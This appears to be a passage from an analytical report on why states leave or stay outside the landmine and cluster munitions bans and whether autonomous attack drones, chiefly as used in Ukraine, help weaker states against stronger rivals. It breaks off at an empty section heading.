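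On 20 February 2026, the day Poland's exit took effect, deputy defence minister Paweł Zalewski announced that Poland would manufacture mines and use them to defend its eastern border. Kyiv Post's *Poland Exits Landmine Ban Treaty, Plans to Deploy Mines Along Eastern Border* described laying them as a possibility. In late November, the headline of Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) still described Europe as only planning for anti-personnel mines.

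The evidence of actual use concerns Ukraine, whose forces seem to have used mines while its government still accepted that the treaty applied. The government has been investigating reports that its forces fired rocket-delivered mines around Izium in 2022, three years before it suspended the treaty. UN News (2025) reported signs of further Ukrainian use in 2024 and 2025, including mines that drones had apparently dropped.

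### Norway and Finland

Norway, a NATO member that borders Russia, has stayed in the landmine ban. When Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty, Norway's foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, acknowledged that Europe's security had changed but said it was vital that states uphold their obligations, according to Counter-IED Report's *Lithuania withdraws from Convention on Cluster Munitions*.

Under the inequality, there are two reasons to expect Norway to stay in the ban. Its border with Russia is only about 200 kilometres long and runs through the thinly populated far north, so mines there would probably add less to its defence than mines along Finland's border would add to Finland's. Norway also had more reputation to lose, because it hosted the final landmine talks and led the campaign against cluster munitions. Either reason could be enough, and comparing just two countries is not enough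 to tell which mattered.

Having allies does not explain the difference in any simple way. Finland belonged to the landmine ban for eleven years without a military alliance, then joined NATO in April 2023 and announced two years later that it would leave the ban. If mines were a substitute for allies, Finland should have wanted them less after joining. Perhaps the threat from Russia grew faster than the reassurance NATO provided, or Finland doubted how quickly help would come. Leaving had also become easier politically, because Poland and the Baltic states were leaving too, and a government attracts less blame when it leaves with others.

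### How the other parties responded

Members of the cluster munitions treaty urged Lithuania to reconsider in September 2024, during its six months' notice, and the ICRC regretted that Lithuania had not listened. In June 2025, 101 Nobel laureates sent an appeal to the president of the landmine treaty, according to Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025). None of the departing states reversed its decision. The other parties could do little except express regret, because Article 20 allows a state to leave.

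The treaty's parties took a harder line on Ukraine's suspension. Austria, Belgium, Colombia, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland objected formally, and France sent the UN a related communication. At their December 2025 meeting, the parties adopted a report stating that the treaty does not allow suspension and that Ukraine remains bound (Norwegian People's Aid, *States Parties Affirm*). They also called on Ukraine to keep working with them. The decision protects the treaty's text and may well discourage other governments from suspending it, but it gave Ukraine no reason to stop using mines during an invasion.

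Members of the cluster munitions treaty held their five-yearly review conference in Vientiane, Laos, from 14 to 18 September 2026. Xinhua's *3rd cluster munitions review conference opens in Laos* (2026) reported that the Lao foreign minister, Thongsavanh Phomvihane, chaired it. His government had circulated a draft declaration in July, the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *CCM Political Declaration, at the occasion of the Third Review Conference* (2026). The draft expressed deep regret at Lithuania's exit, warned that it might set a precedent and promised more effort to prevent other withdrawals. It also stated that humanitarian harm outweighs any perceived military utility. Lithuania had argued that newer munitions leave fewer unexploded bomblets. The draft responded that the treaty prohibits all cluster munitions "without exceptions", though the treaty does exempt a few weapons that seek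 out single targets.

In Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Third Review Conference Condemns Cluster Munitions Use* (2026), Heng Ratana, the head of Cambodia's mine clearance agency, says the conference condemned any use of cluster munitions by anyone. He also says Thai forces scattered six to seven million submunitions over Cambodian territory, a figure from one side of that conflict. Humanity & Inclusion's *2026 Monitor Warns of Growing Threats to Cluster Munition Ban* (2026) lists Thailand, Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Ukraine among the countries that used the weapon in 2025. None of the five belongs to the treaty banning it, and Cambodia had also stayed outside the treaty. Thailand has a better-equipped army than Cambodia, so the weapon did not offset a military disadvantage in that conflict.

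### Weak only beside Russia

Weakness in absolute terms does not explain why five states left the landmine ban. All five are rich by world standards and belong to NATO and the European Union, and Poland has one of NATO's largest armies. Malawi and dozens of other poor countries with small forces have stayed in the treaty.

The claim that weaker states resist bans holds up better when weakness is measured against a state's neighbours, since the five states left after their stronger neighbour had become more dangerous. The exits fit poorly with Bae's finding that security worries weigh more with poorer countries, since these governments could have paid for substitutes and some had already done so. They also show the limits of the link Karlas and Risse found between democracy and support for arms control, because all five are democracies whose parliaments approved the decision.

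The five withdrawals should not count as five separate confirmations, however. Lithuania wrote that it had consulted its regional partners, and the four defence ministers made their recommendation together. The withdrawals are closer to one regional decision and a second, partly independent one by Finland. SIPRI's *Conventional arms control and the regulation of inhumane weapons* offers a broader explanation, that many states now put military advantage ahead of arms control because they fear helping their adversaries. That would apply to strong states as much as weak ones, and would help explain why the withdrawals came in 2025 and not in 2022.

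The threat from Russia alone does not easily explain when these states left. Finland and Poland continued destroying their mines after Russia took Crimea in 2014, Poland until April 2016. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, more than three years passed before the first state gave notice that it was leaving the landmine ban.

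## Did the bans change states that never joined?

A government that never joins a treaty may still stop making or using the banned weapon. Political scientists call the spread of standards of acceptable conduct from state to state norm diffusion. Because of it, a weaker state that refuses to sign a ban may still find the weapon too embarrassing to use.

### How a rule spreads

Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described how new international rules usually spread in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). Campaigners first persuade a few governments to adopt a rule. Once about a third of the world's states have adopted it, including some whose support is essential, many others follow quickly, mainly because they want other governments and their own citizens to think well of them. Finnemore and Sikkink called this rush a norm cascade. One of their examples was the landmine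 ban. About 60 states supported it by May 1997. Britain and France, which had both made mines, began supporting it in the middle of the year, and about 120 states signed in December.

Richard Price's *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998) explains how the landmine campaign got that far. Mines had been weapons "of no particular ill repute", and armies thought them indispensable. Doctors and charities published figures from field hospitals and photographs of people who had lost legs. Campaigners compared mines with chemical and nuclear weapons, which most people already abhorred, a tactic Price calls "grafting". They also demanded that each government explain in public why it needed mines, whereas critics had previously had to prove that mines were unacceptable.

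The stigma did not rest entirely on good evidence. Rosert and Sauer (2020) note in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* that campaigners presented civilians as the most likely victims "despite data to the contrary". The campaign also published lists to shame governments that opposed a ban and praise those that supported it.

Stigma can also affect states that never joined a ban. A government outside the Mine Ban Treaty faces no inspections or deadlines, but it still has to answer questions about its mines, and it may decide that keeping them is not worth the trouble. Rosert and Sauer cite Adam Bower's view that the treaty has a "social power" that leads even outsiders to comply.

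### What outsiders gave up

Production changed the most. According to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, more than 50 states have made anti-personnel mines at some time, and as many as 40 have stopped. Most of the 40 joined the treaty, which required them to stop, so the 16 producers that never joined are a better test. The table sorts these 16 by what they were doing in 2025. It also separates out the states that are clearly weaker than a rival, using the same test applied earlier to the membership lists.

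| Production in 2025 | Clearly weaker than a rival | Other outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | None | Egypt, Israel, Nepal, United States |
| No known production, but no promise to stay out of it | Armenia, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Pakistan, Vietnam | China, Singapore |
| Apparently producing or developing mines | India | Myanmar, Russia, South Korea |

Twelve of the 16 have no known production, which is a large change for states the treaty does not bind. But the seven weaker states have all kept the option to produce mines, roughly as the inequality would suggest for a government that values mines in a war and sees little use for a production line in peacetime. Some of them may also be less restrained than their place in the middle row suggests. Iran advertised fragmentation mines for export in 2024 or 2025, and North Korea publishes almost nothing about its arms industry.

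It is hard to tell how much of this the ban caused. Mines last for decades, so a state with large stocks has little reason to make more. Gleditsch and colleagues found no clear effect of signing on mine use among treaty members, and it would be odd if the treaty had restrained outsiders more. American policy shows how weak the treaty's influence on outsiders can be. The campaign took the United States off its list of producers in 2014, put it back in 2020 when President Trump lifted the restrictions, and took it off again in 2022 under President Biden. Both reversals followed a change in the party in power, while American security changed little.

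Trade in mines also shrank, and this probably affected weaker states more directly than shame did. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in October 1992, five years before the treaty. Treaty members may not sell or give mines to anyone, so as membership grew, states without their own factories had fewer places to buy them. Sri Lanka complained about this during its civil war, then joined in 2017, eight years after the war ended. The loss of suppliers may help explain why threatened states without a mine industry hardly ever stayed outside the treaty.

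Between 1997 and 2024, votes for the annual UN resolution supporting the treaty rose from 142 to 173, while abstentions peaked at 23 in 2002 and 2003 and then fell to 14. Much of the rise in support came from the treaty gaining members, who nearly always vote for the resolution. The 13 states that voted for it year after year before joining the treaty, among them Nigeria, Oman and Türkiye, are better evidence of change. Two of them, Estonia and Finland, have since left the treaty, and both regularly voted for the resolution until they left. Another 13 states have consistently abstained, and none of them has moved towards the treaty.

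Many of these abstainers have accepted limits short of a ban. India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are all bound by the CCW's 1996 rules on mines, and Cuba and Uzbekistan are bound by an older, weaker version. The 1996 rules let an army lay anti-personnel mines if it fences and guards the minefield or uses mines that destroy or deactivate themselves. Iran, North Korea and Syria have accepted no treaty limits on mines.

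### Who still lays mines

The campaign's yearly reports begin in 1999, so they do not count users from before the treaty. The 2025 report, which covers mid-2024 to October 2025, lists four states outside the treaty as having laid new anti-personnel mines: Iran, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia. Ukraine, still a member, apparently laid some too. The 2026 report names the same five states, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

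Only four of the 31 states outside the ban used mines, but this is weak evidence of restraint because most of the other 27 were not fighting a ground war and had no occasion to lay them. Israel is the most notable exception, since it fought in Gaza and Lebanon during the period and is not among the four. It also had aircraft, drones and artillery that its enemies could not match, so it probably lost little military advantage by leaving its mines in storage.

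The states outside the ban that did use mines used them heavily. Russia has laid at least 13 types in Ukraine since February 2022, some of them made as recently as 2021. Myanmar's army increased its mine-laying in the two years before October 2025. The country's civil war, in which both sides use mines, accounted for 1,891 recorded casualties in 2025, and almost two-thirds of Myanmar's townships have some contamination. Worldwide, recorded casualties from factory-made anti-personnel mines tripled between 2020 and 2024 to 1,540, the most since 2011.

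Little of this use looks like a weaker state holding off a stronger one. Russia and Myanmar's army are stronger than their opponents. Iran is weaker than Israel, but its Revolutionary Guard laid mines along the borders with Afghanistan and Pakistan, far from any likely Israeli attack and more probably to stop smugglers or militants. North Korea laid mines facing the stronger South, but also along its border with China, its main ally, where they are more likely meant to stop North Koreans from leaving. Ukraine is the only government using mines against a stronger invader, and it had joined the ban. Armed groups, which are usually the weaker side, laid mines in 13 countries, ten of them members of the treaty.

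The rule against cluster munitions has spread less. Members followed it in 2025, but five non-members used the weapons. MAG (2026) reports at least 1,063 recorded casualties from these weapons in 2025, nearly 240 per cent more than in 2024 and among the highest totals on record. About 87 per cent were civilians.

### Excuses

The United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine in July 2023. On 20 November 2024 it announced that it would also send anti-personnel mines, followed by a second shipment on 2 December. These transfers ended a 32-year moratorium on mine exports and contradicted the Biden administration's own 2022 landmine policy. Ukraine was a member of the Mine Ban Treaty at the time, so the mine shipments helped it break its obligations.

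American officials felt they had to explain the decisions to send Ukraine cluster shells and mines. They said that no more than 2.35 per cent of the submunitions in their shells failed to explode, against 30 to 40 per cent for Russian ones, and that Ukraine had promised in writing not to fire them into towns. They said the mines would stop working when their batteries ran down. These explanations may be a sign that the norm still has force, since officials do not usually give such assurances when they send rifles, but Ukraine still received the mines.

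In 1986, in a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States, the International Court of Justice reasoned that when a state breaks a rule but defends itself by appealing to an exception within the rule, its behaviour tends to confirm the rule. A state that denies the rule altogether weakens it. On this test, the American explanations do not confirm the landmine ban, because the ban has no exception for mines with batteries. They fit the CCW's 1996 rules quite well, as does Singapore's statement at the UN that it opposes the "indiscriminate use" of mines.

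The rule that has spread to states outside the treaty is mostly that mines need limits. This is a real change from 1990, when few governments thought they had to justify using mines, but it falls well short of the treaty. A weaker state can easily accept such a rule, since it could keep its minefields and promise to fence them.

A denial is better evidence that a rule has force, because a government that lies about a weapon accepts that using it would be shameful. In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia of laying new mines along their disputed border after several Thai soldiers were wounded. Thailand requested clarification through the UN Secretary-General, as the treaty allows, and briefed 40 diplomats in Geneva. Cambodia replied that the mines were old, though a British mine expert judged from photographs that they had been in the ground for a few months at most. Ukraine likewise officially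 reported in April 2025 that it made no anti-personnel mines, while Ukrainian groups were posting about mines they had built for drones to drop, some with 3D-printed parts. All three countries belong to the treaty, however. The army of Myanmar, which has not joined, faces no similar embarrassment and doesn't seem to look for ways to avoid it.

Reputation also matters only if breaking the rule has consequences. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines described other members' reaction to Ukraine's suspension, the withdrawals and the accusations against Cambodia as "relatively muted". The United States was the largest donor to mine clearance in the year it sent mines to Ukraine, and few governments that depend on such money would want to criticise it loudly.

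### Why autonomous weapons are harder to stigmatise

Rosert and Sauer compared the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of charities founded in 2013, with the earlier campaigns against landmines and against blinding lasers, which the CCW banned in 1995. They concluded that it had copied those campaigns too closely.

People could photograph landmine victims, and a missing leg pointed to the weapon that had caused it. Autonomous weapons had no iconic victims when Rosert and Sauer wrote in 2020, and they leave no characteristic wound. A person killed by a drone that chose its own target has the same injuries as one killed by a drone with a pilot. The phrase "killer robots" attracts attention, but Rosert and Sauer think it also makes the subject sound like science fiction, which helps governments argue that talks are premature.

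Stigma also works best when people can see a clear line between the bad weapon and the acceptable ones. Landmines are objects, but autonomy is a function that software can add to almost any weapon, by degrees, and that a crew can switch on for one task and off for the next. Under the chair's reading, the description adopted in September 2026 covers whatever a system is capable of doing, so an observer on the ground could not see which systems it covers.

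The difficulty of proving violations matters most for states outside a treaty. Investigators could identify the Russian mines in Ukraine from their shape and factory markings, and the British expert could judge the age of the mines on the Thai border. But the only evidence of whether a human approved a particular drone strike might be in the attacker's own records. A government that never joined a treaty on autonomous weapons could therefore deny breaking the norm, and nobody could easily contradict it.

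The legal argument against autonomous weapons is weaker too. Campaigners could say that mines were indiscriminate because a mine can't tell a soldier from a child. Autonomous weapons might comply with the laws of war in some uses, and Rosert and Sauer accept that better technology could make them more compliant than remotely piloted weapons. They do violate the principle that a human should keep meaningful control over the use of force, but that principle was not yet a binding rule.

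Finally, armies expect a great deal from autonomous weapons, which need fewer people, can keep working when an enemy jams their radio links, and react faster than a human operator can. Campaigners against landmines could cite studies showing that mines rarely decided wars. That argument would be difficult to make about autonomous weapons now, and any damage to a state's reputation has to be greater to outweigh a larger V.

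Rosert and Sauer therefore advised campaigners to argue instead that letting a machine decide to kill reduces a person to an object, which would be wrong even if the machine never made a mistake. They also recommended asking for a duty to keep humans in control rather than a ban, and staying in the CCW while trying to replace consensus with majority voting. Changing the voting rule seems the least realistic proposal, since the governments that benefit from a veto would have to give it up.

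### The campaigners' reply

Human Rights Watch and Harvard's law clinic argued in *Precedent for Preemption* (2015) that campaigners need not wait for victims, because the ban on blinding lasers shows that states can outlaw a weapon before armies use it widely. Rosert and Sauer's own history of that ban partly supports this argument. Around thirty militaries were interested in lasers, and the United States went from opposing a ban to leading the effort for one. But blindness is an injury everyone can imagine, and the ban took little away from anyone because it covers only lasers designed to blind people permanently. Armies kept the lasers they use to measure distances and guide bombs. The ban is a good precedent for prohibiting a narrow group of autonomous weapons that nobody is counting on, but not for restricting cheap drones.

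The campaign's 2019 treaty elements combined prohibitions with a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, which is close to what Rosert and Sauer recommended a few months later. This duty addresses the problem of function because it can apply whatever the weapon looks like. But it doesn't help outside observers detect violations, so it would probably change the conduct of members more than that of states that never joined.

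Campaigners can reply that armies, including Japan's, also said landmines had military value and then gave them up. They can also point to the 1997 landmine negotiations as an alternative to the CCW. Those negotiations let states decide by a two-thirds majority and gave full voting rights only to states that supported a ban. China, India and Russia did not take part, and the treaty went ahead without them. The same method would probably leave more of the important producers of autonomous weapons outside the treaty, subject only to whatever pressure the norm created.

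### Which weaker states would feel the pressure

Aid is the most obvious source of pressure on a poor state, but donors have not made landmine aid depend on joining the treaty. Syria, which has not joined, was one of four countries that received two-thirds of international funding for mine victims in 2024. Ukraine alone received a third of all mine-action aid, while Chad, Guinea-Bissau, Mauritania and Niger, all members, received almost nothing. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) reports that support is going increasingly to a few countries with continuing wars. Aid can also disappear for reasons unrelated to a recipient's conduct. Global Issues' *Landmine casualties hit four-year high as treaty setbacks deepen* (2025) reports that an American funding freeze that year helped shut down programmes in several countries, including Colombia and Zimbabwe, both treaty members.

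States that want to join an alliance have a stronger reason to conform. The three Baltic states joined the landmine ban around the time they entered the European Union and NATO. The pressure seems to fade once a state is inside, since all three have now left the ban without losing their place in either organisation. It also does not work on every applicant, as Georgia has sought membership of both for years and has never joined the ban. All 27 members of the European Union belonged to the treaty until December 2025, which allowed the EU to take a common position, but only 22 belong now.

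Neighbours may influence a state's decision to join more than donors do. In June 2025 the Marshall Islands, which had just ratified the treaty, urged other Pacific states to follow. Tonga, which had already promised to promote the treaty in the region, joined five days later, leaving Micronesia as the only Pacific Islands Forum member outside it. African states jointly criticised the European withdrawals, and 51 of the African Union's 55 members belong to the treaty. Most of these countries had little use for mines, so a little peer pressure could be enough to persuade them to join.

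A norm against autonomous weapons would probably first affect the same sort of state, one that has no dangerous rival, has allies that accept the rule, and was unlikely to use the weapons anyway. It would also affect a threatened state that buys its weapons from treaty members, because its suppliers would stop selling it autonomous ones. Pakistan faces a stronger rival and buys most of its arms from China, so it would feel very little of either pressure unless China joined.

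## Do autonomous weapons help the weaker side?

The treaties under discussion would leave remotely piloted drones legal, so V, the value a weaker state would give up, is only what autonomy adds to those drones. Autonomy could add a lot if the enemy can jam the state's radio signals, but very little if the state's pilots already hit their targets.

To help the weaker side much, a weapon has to be cheap and quick to learn, and it should save soldiers, because a weaker army is usually short of them. It must also be hard to jam and made from parts that a state with few allies can get. A simple design is easy for the weaker state to copy, but its rivals can copy it just as easily.

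The table compares landmines with two kinds of drone on these points. Most of the drone figures come from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. Kateryna Bondar interviewed Ukrainian officials and manufacturers for the report.

| | Landmine | Remotely piloted attack drone | Attack drone that guides itself |
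|---|---|---|---|
| Unit price | From about $3 | A few hundred dollars | The same, plus $50–100 for a guidance module |
| Training | Short for laying, longer for planning a minefield | Many hours of flying | 30 minutes to a day for the guided part |
| Soldiers saved | Holds ground with nobody present | Pilot stays well back but flies one drone at a time | Each pilot hits more targets |
| Parts | Explosive and a simple fuse | Motors, batteries and cameras, many of them Chinese | The same, plus a small computer, often with American chips |
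| Jamming | No signal to jam | Losing the radio link usually ends the attack | Little effect once the drone has locked on |
| Copying | Designs are decades old | Weeks | Weeks for the hardware, longer for encrypted software |

Mines and drones are only partial substitutes, because a mine works only if the enemy comes to it, while a drone can attack a truck a hundred kilometres behind the front.

### How a drone finishes an attack alone

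The most common attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view drones, or FPVs, which a pilot steers by live video from the drone's camera. Russian units protect valuable vehicles with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot loses control in the last seconds of the attack. Hills and buildings can block the signal too, and the video may arrive two or three seconds late, which makes a moving truck hard to hit.

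The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a module with a camera and a small computer that fits on an ordinary FPV drone. The pilot finds a truck on the screen and flips a switch. One program then follows the truck while another flies the drone. CSIS found that such systems could recognise targets from an average of about a kilometre away in combat, far enough to lock on before the drone comes within range of a jammer.

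The pilot still chose the truck, so under the chair's reading of the September 2026 description this drone is not an autonomous weapon. The Kyiv Independent compared the technique to the focus tracking long found in good cameras. The Hornet, an American-made drone with a range of more than 200 kilometres, goes further. It can detect, track and attack targets by itself, as Rozouvan reported in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (2026), so it may fit the description even when an operator approves each strike.

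The clearest case of a drone choosing its own targets is Russia's V2U. Early V2Us had a mobile-phone modem, but those that Ukraine recovered in October and November 2025 had no radio link, according to Bondar's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026). Nobody could have been steering them. A few months earlier, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* described drones that generally still needed an operator to identify the target. The V2U does not seem to choose targets well. In May 2025, seven of them reportedly left their planned route, circled over a group of vehicles and civilians, and attacked.

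In principle, one person could launch dozens of such drones, but the evidence for this is thin. Ukrainian swarms were still small experiments in early 2025, and Bondar's account of V2Us flying in groups of six or seven, apparently recognising each other by painted wing markings, is partly inferred from footage. So far, the reduction in personnel has come mainly from better aim. A pilot who flies ten drones a day destroys one or two targets at a 15 per cent hit rate and seven or eight at 75 per cent.

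### What Ukraine has measured

Ukrainian operators told CSIS that most FPV drone missions have a success rate of only 10 to 15 per cent, or 30 to 50 per cent with a highly skilled pilot. CSIS puts the rate with self-guidance at 70 to 80 per cent, so one or two drones can do the work of eight or nine without it.

Suppose that a drone costs $500, the guidance module adds $100 and no drone comes back. If a beginner hits 15 per cent of the time without the module, each hit takes 6.7 drones on average and costs about $3,300. If the module raises the hit rate to 75 per cent, each hit takes 1.3 drones and costs $800. For a skilled pilot who already hits 40 per cent of the time, the module would cut the cost per hit only from $1,250 to $800. Guidance therefore helps most in an army of beginners, which a weaker state in a sudden war is likely to have.

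These figures probably come largely from the companies that sell the modules. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, told the Kyiv Independent that one brigade's hit rate had risen from 20 to 80 per cent, and CSIS had also interviewed him. But at the prices above, a module pays for itself even if it raises a beginner's hit rate only from 15 to 18 per cent.

A trial in September 2026 provides better evidence. Seven manufacturers' drones had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that six of the seven hit it in at least two of three attempts. A drone with a 75 per cent hit rate would pass this test about 84 per cent of the time, so six passes is roughly what we would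 expect from the CSIS figures. If every drone hit only half the time, six or more would pass in one trial out of sixteen. The trial did not reproduce a battlefield, though, where the vehicle's crew would be shooting back.

The ministry also reported that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since January, and that a human still decides on each strike. But the technology has spread more slowly than the military wanted. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-guided drones in 2024, about 0.5 per cent of the roughly 2 million drones it built that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that the military wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have AI guidance. The military almost certainly missed that target. Ukraine claimed 819,737 drone strikes in 2025, according to Army Technology (2026), or about 68,000 a month. If half of them had used AI guidance, a tenfold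 rise would mean 340,000 guided strikes a month by September 2026, five times the monthly total for all drones in 2025.

Use of longer-range drones has probably grown fastest. Rozouvan's source said Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in the three months to September 2026, most with AI guidance. RSIS's *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026), a commentary from a Singaporean school of international studies, puts the cost of these drones at thousands of dollars each and links them to a change in the war. In May 2026, analysts identified 130 strikes by such drones on Russian supply vehicles, and Russia had a net loss of territory for the first time in years. The timing fits, but other things also changed during those months, so it is hard to say how much of the shift the drones caused.

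Ground robots are at an earlier stage. Militarnyi's *TENCORE's Autonomous AI KIT Module Enables Over 30% Savings in UGVs* (2026) cites a combat unit's statistics to support its claim that a self-driving module saves more than 30 per cent of robots. On 2 December 2026, Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) reported what it called the first AI-controlled mission by a ground robot in combat.

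### Ukraine, the Red Sea and Sudan

A cheap weapon helps the weaker side when that side is less outmatched in it than in the weapons it replaces. Ukraine could not have matched Russia's air force or its output of artillery shells, but it built about 2 million drones in 2024, while Vladimir Putin claimed that Russia built about 1.5 million. Drones also make it dangerous to move, so they mostly favour the side holding ground, as mines favoured Russia when it was defending in 2023. Both effects help Ukraine, which is defending most of the front.

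Yemen's Houthi movement used cheap weapons against much richer navies. From November 2023 it fired drones and missiles at merchant ships in and around the Red Sea, and most large container lines sent their ships around Africa instead. American and European warships shot down drones worth tens of thousands of dollars with missiles that cost a million or more. Autonomy had little to do with this success. Most Houthi drones flew to coordinates set before launch, and the Houthis sank ships in 2024 and 2025 mainly with missiles and explosives delivered by boat. A drone that could find a ship by itself would be more dangerous, because a ship can move far from the set coordinates during a long flight.

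Defenders can also gain the cost advantage. Livingstone (2026), in *These are Ukraine's $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy*, reported that the United States and its allies used billions of dollars' worth of missiles in three days against Iranian attacks. Common estimates put an Iranian Shahed drone at $20,000 to $50,000 and a Patriot interceptor at about $4 million, so a defender using Patriots pays at least 80 times as much as the attacker. With a $1,000 interceptor drone, the attacker pays at least 20 times as much as the defender, if one interceptor is enough. Autonomy makes these interceptors easier to use. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* reported that one had automated 95 per cent of an attack on a Shahed in the Kharkiv region. These interceptors help Ukraine, but rich states can also buy them to defend against cheap drones at a lower cost.

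Recent African wars offer little evidence that drones favour the weaker side. In 2021 Ethiopia's government used imported armed drones to help turn back Tigrayan forces advancing towards the capital. In Sudan, both the army and the paramilitary force fighting it use imported drones. Inter Press Service's *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026) repeats a Sudanese official's statement that a single drone attack killed more than 150 people. In both wars, the benefit from drones seems to have depended more on having a generous foreign supplier than on being the weaker side.

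### Air defence and skilled crews

*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) makes the most thorough argument against drones as equalizers, based on the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. It describes air warfare as a contest between hiding and finding, in which each side tries to locate the other's aircraft and radars without exposing its own. Drones have little to hide behind in the sky, so they survive against good air defences only with help from jammers, decoys, reconnaissance and well-trained planners, most of which a poor state lacks.

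Azerbaijan was the stronger side in its 2020 war with Armenia, though many commentators credited drones with its victory. Its defence budget was $2.2 billion against Armenia's $638 million, and Turkey supplied it with drones, electronic warfare units and experienced advisers. Armenia had few drones and turned to ballistic missiles as a last resort. When fog kept Azerbaijan's drones away from the decisive battle at Shusha, about 400 of its special forces soldiers fought for the city with rocket launchers and anti-tank missiles. Calcara and colleagues concluded that drones had no equalizing effect between strong and weak states. They applied this to countries with a much more powerful neighbour, including Ukraine, and wrote that "drones alone are not sufficient to overcome conventional military inferiority".

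Their evidence covers drones weighing more than 600 kilograms, which are expensive to lose. An army can lose eight small drones to hit one vehicle and still gain from the exchange, so the argument about air defence has held up poorly for small drones. The argument about integration has held up better, since Ukraine's attack drones rely on reconnaissance drones to find targets and on Delta, a shared digital map, to pass on their positions. Artillery also still matters. In August 2026, as Petrov reported in *Ukrainian Defence Minister outlines UAV interception gains and capability shortfalls*, the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that Ukraine needed newer shells because guns firing the old ones had to come within range of Russian drones.

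Scholars still disagree about whether drones have revolutionized warfare. Pettyjohn denied that drones would decide the war in Ukraine in *Drones are Transforming the Battlefield in Ukraine But in an Evolutionary Fashion* (2024), and the Modern War Institute has published a similar view, that drones are a tactical innovation like the machine gun or the tank. Other observers think drones have made tanks and helicopters largely obsolete at the front. For weaker states, the size of the change matters less than who gains from it, since drones could transform war and still help both sides equally. According to the academic article *The drone revolution?*, most studies of drones' effectiveness draw on American interventions, which teach little about a small country defending itself.

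### Money and organisation

Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) explains the spread of new ways of fighting by how much money they take and how much an armed force must reorganise to use them. Expensive innovations favour countries that are already powerful. Cheap ones that require a lot of reorganisation can favour newcomers, who have fewer old habits to give up. Andrea and Mauro Gilli made a related point about drones in *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (The Diplomat, 2016), calling the common fear that drones would spread power around the world misplaced.

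Guided drones look like Horowitz's cheap but demanding kind of innovation. The software is not expensive to develop. Ukrainian defence technology companies attracted only about $129 million of investment in 2025, according to KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026), though secret deals probably make the real total higher. The largest deals were in AI and software. The industry and data behind the software are much harder to copy. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* reports around 500 drone manufacturers in Ukraine, up from seven in 2022, and cites an estimate that the country collected the equivalent of 228 years of drone video in 2024 alone. Volunteers and private companies helped to label the footage to train software to recognise Russian equipment. The state now uses combat data to decide which drones to buy.

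All this takes money as well as talent. *Ukraine contracted $8 billion in drones this year* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports a sum more than twelve times Armenia's entire defence budget in 2020. Armenia could afford thousands of guided drones, but it could not buy the system that makes Ukraine's so effective, at least without help. Ukraine has offered to share its footage with allies, so weaker states among them might gain some of what they cannot build themselves.

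Russia's experience suggests that the newcomer's advantage does not last. Its army was unprepared for drone warfare in 2022, and volunteer groups such as Project Archangel trained operators faster than the official schools did. The defence ministry then began copying them. It founded Rubicon, a combined combat unit and training centre, in August 2024, and set up a separate drone branch of the armed forces the following year. Bondar reports that Ukrainian units noticed abrupt improvements in Russian tactics.

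### Chips, links and models

Autonomy removes one form of foreign dependence and adds another. A drone that guides itself needs no satellite link during the attack, which would appeal to a state that relies on an American company for such links. But it needs an onboard computer. Among 705 AI-relevant parts in captured Russian drones, Bondar found that American companies accounted for 57 per cent of the processors and 69 per cent of the memory. China supplied less than 9 per cent of all the parts.

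These parts are mostly ordinary commercial electronics, and four years of sanctions have not kept them out of Russian drones. The V2U, for example, carries a small Nvidia computer on a Chinese circuit board. A small state under sanctions would probably find such parts too, though it might pay more and get fewer than Russia, which has more money and trading partners.

Finished weapons are easier for a supplier to withhold. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence describes impressive independence in *95% of drones procured for the Defence Forces are Ukrainian-made*, but a drone assembled in Kyiv may still contain imported motors and chips, and China has banned the sale of key components to Ukraine. The Hornet and its guidance software come from an American company. Such help can stop quickly, as it did when Washington suspended military aid and intelligence to Ukraine for about a week in March 2025.

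Software is much harder to withhold. The V2U reportedly recognises targets with YOLOv5, a vision program anyone can download. ZIR, a Ukrainian company, trained its target recognition on publicly available data and uses a free autopilot program. Bondar also describes Russia building military and government applications on open-weight language models, which developers publish for anyone to run, including Llama from the United States and Qwen from China. These large models help with reading reports and planning, while drones use much smaller programs that fit on a cheap chip. Free software lowers the cost of entry for a poor state, but also for its rival. Combat footage, trained people and factories remain scarce.

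### More of the same weapon

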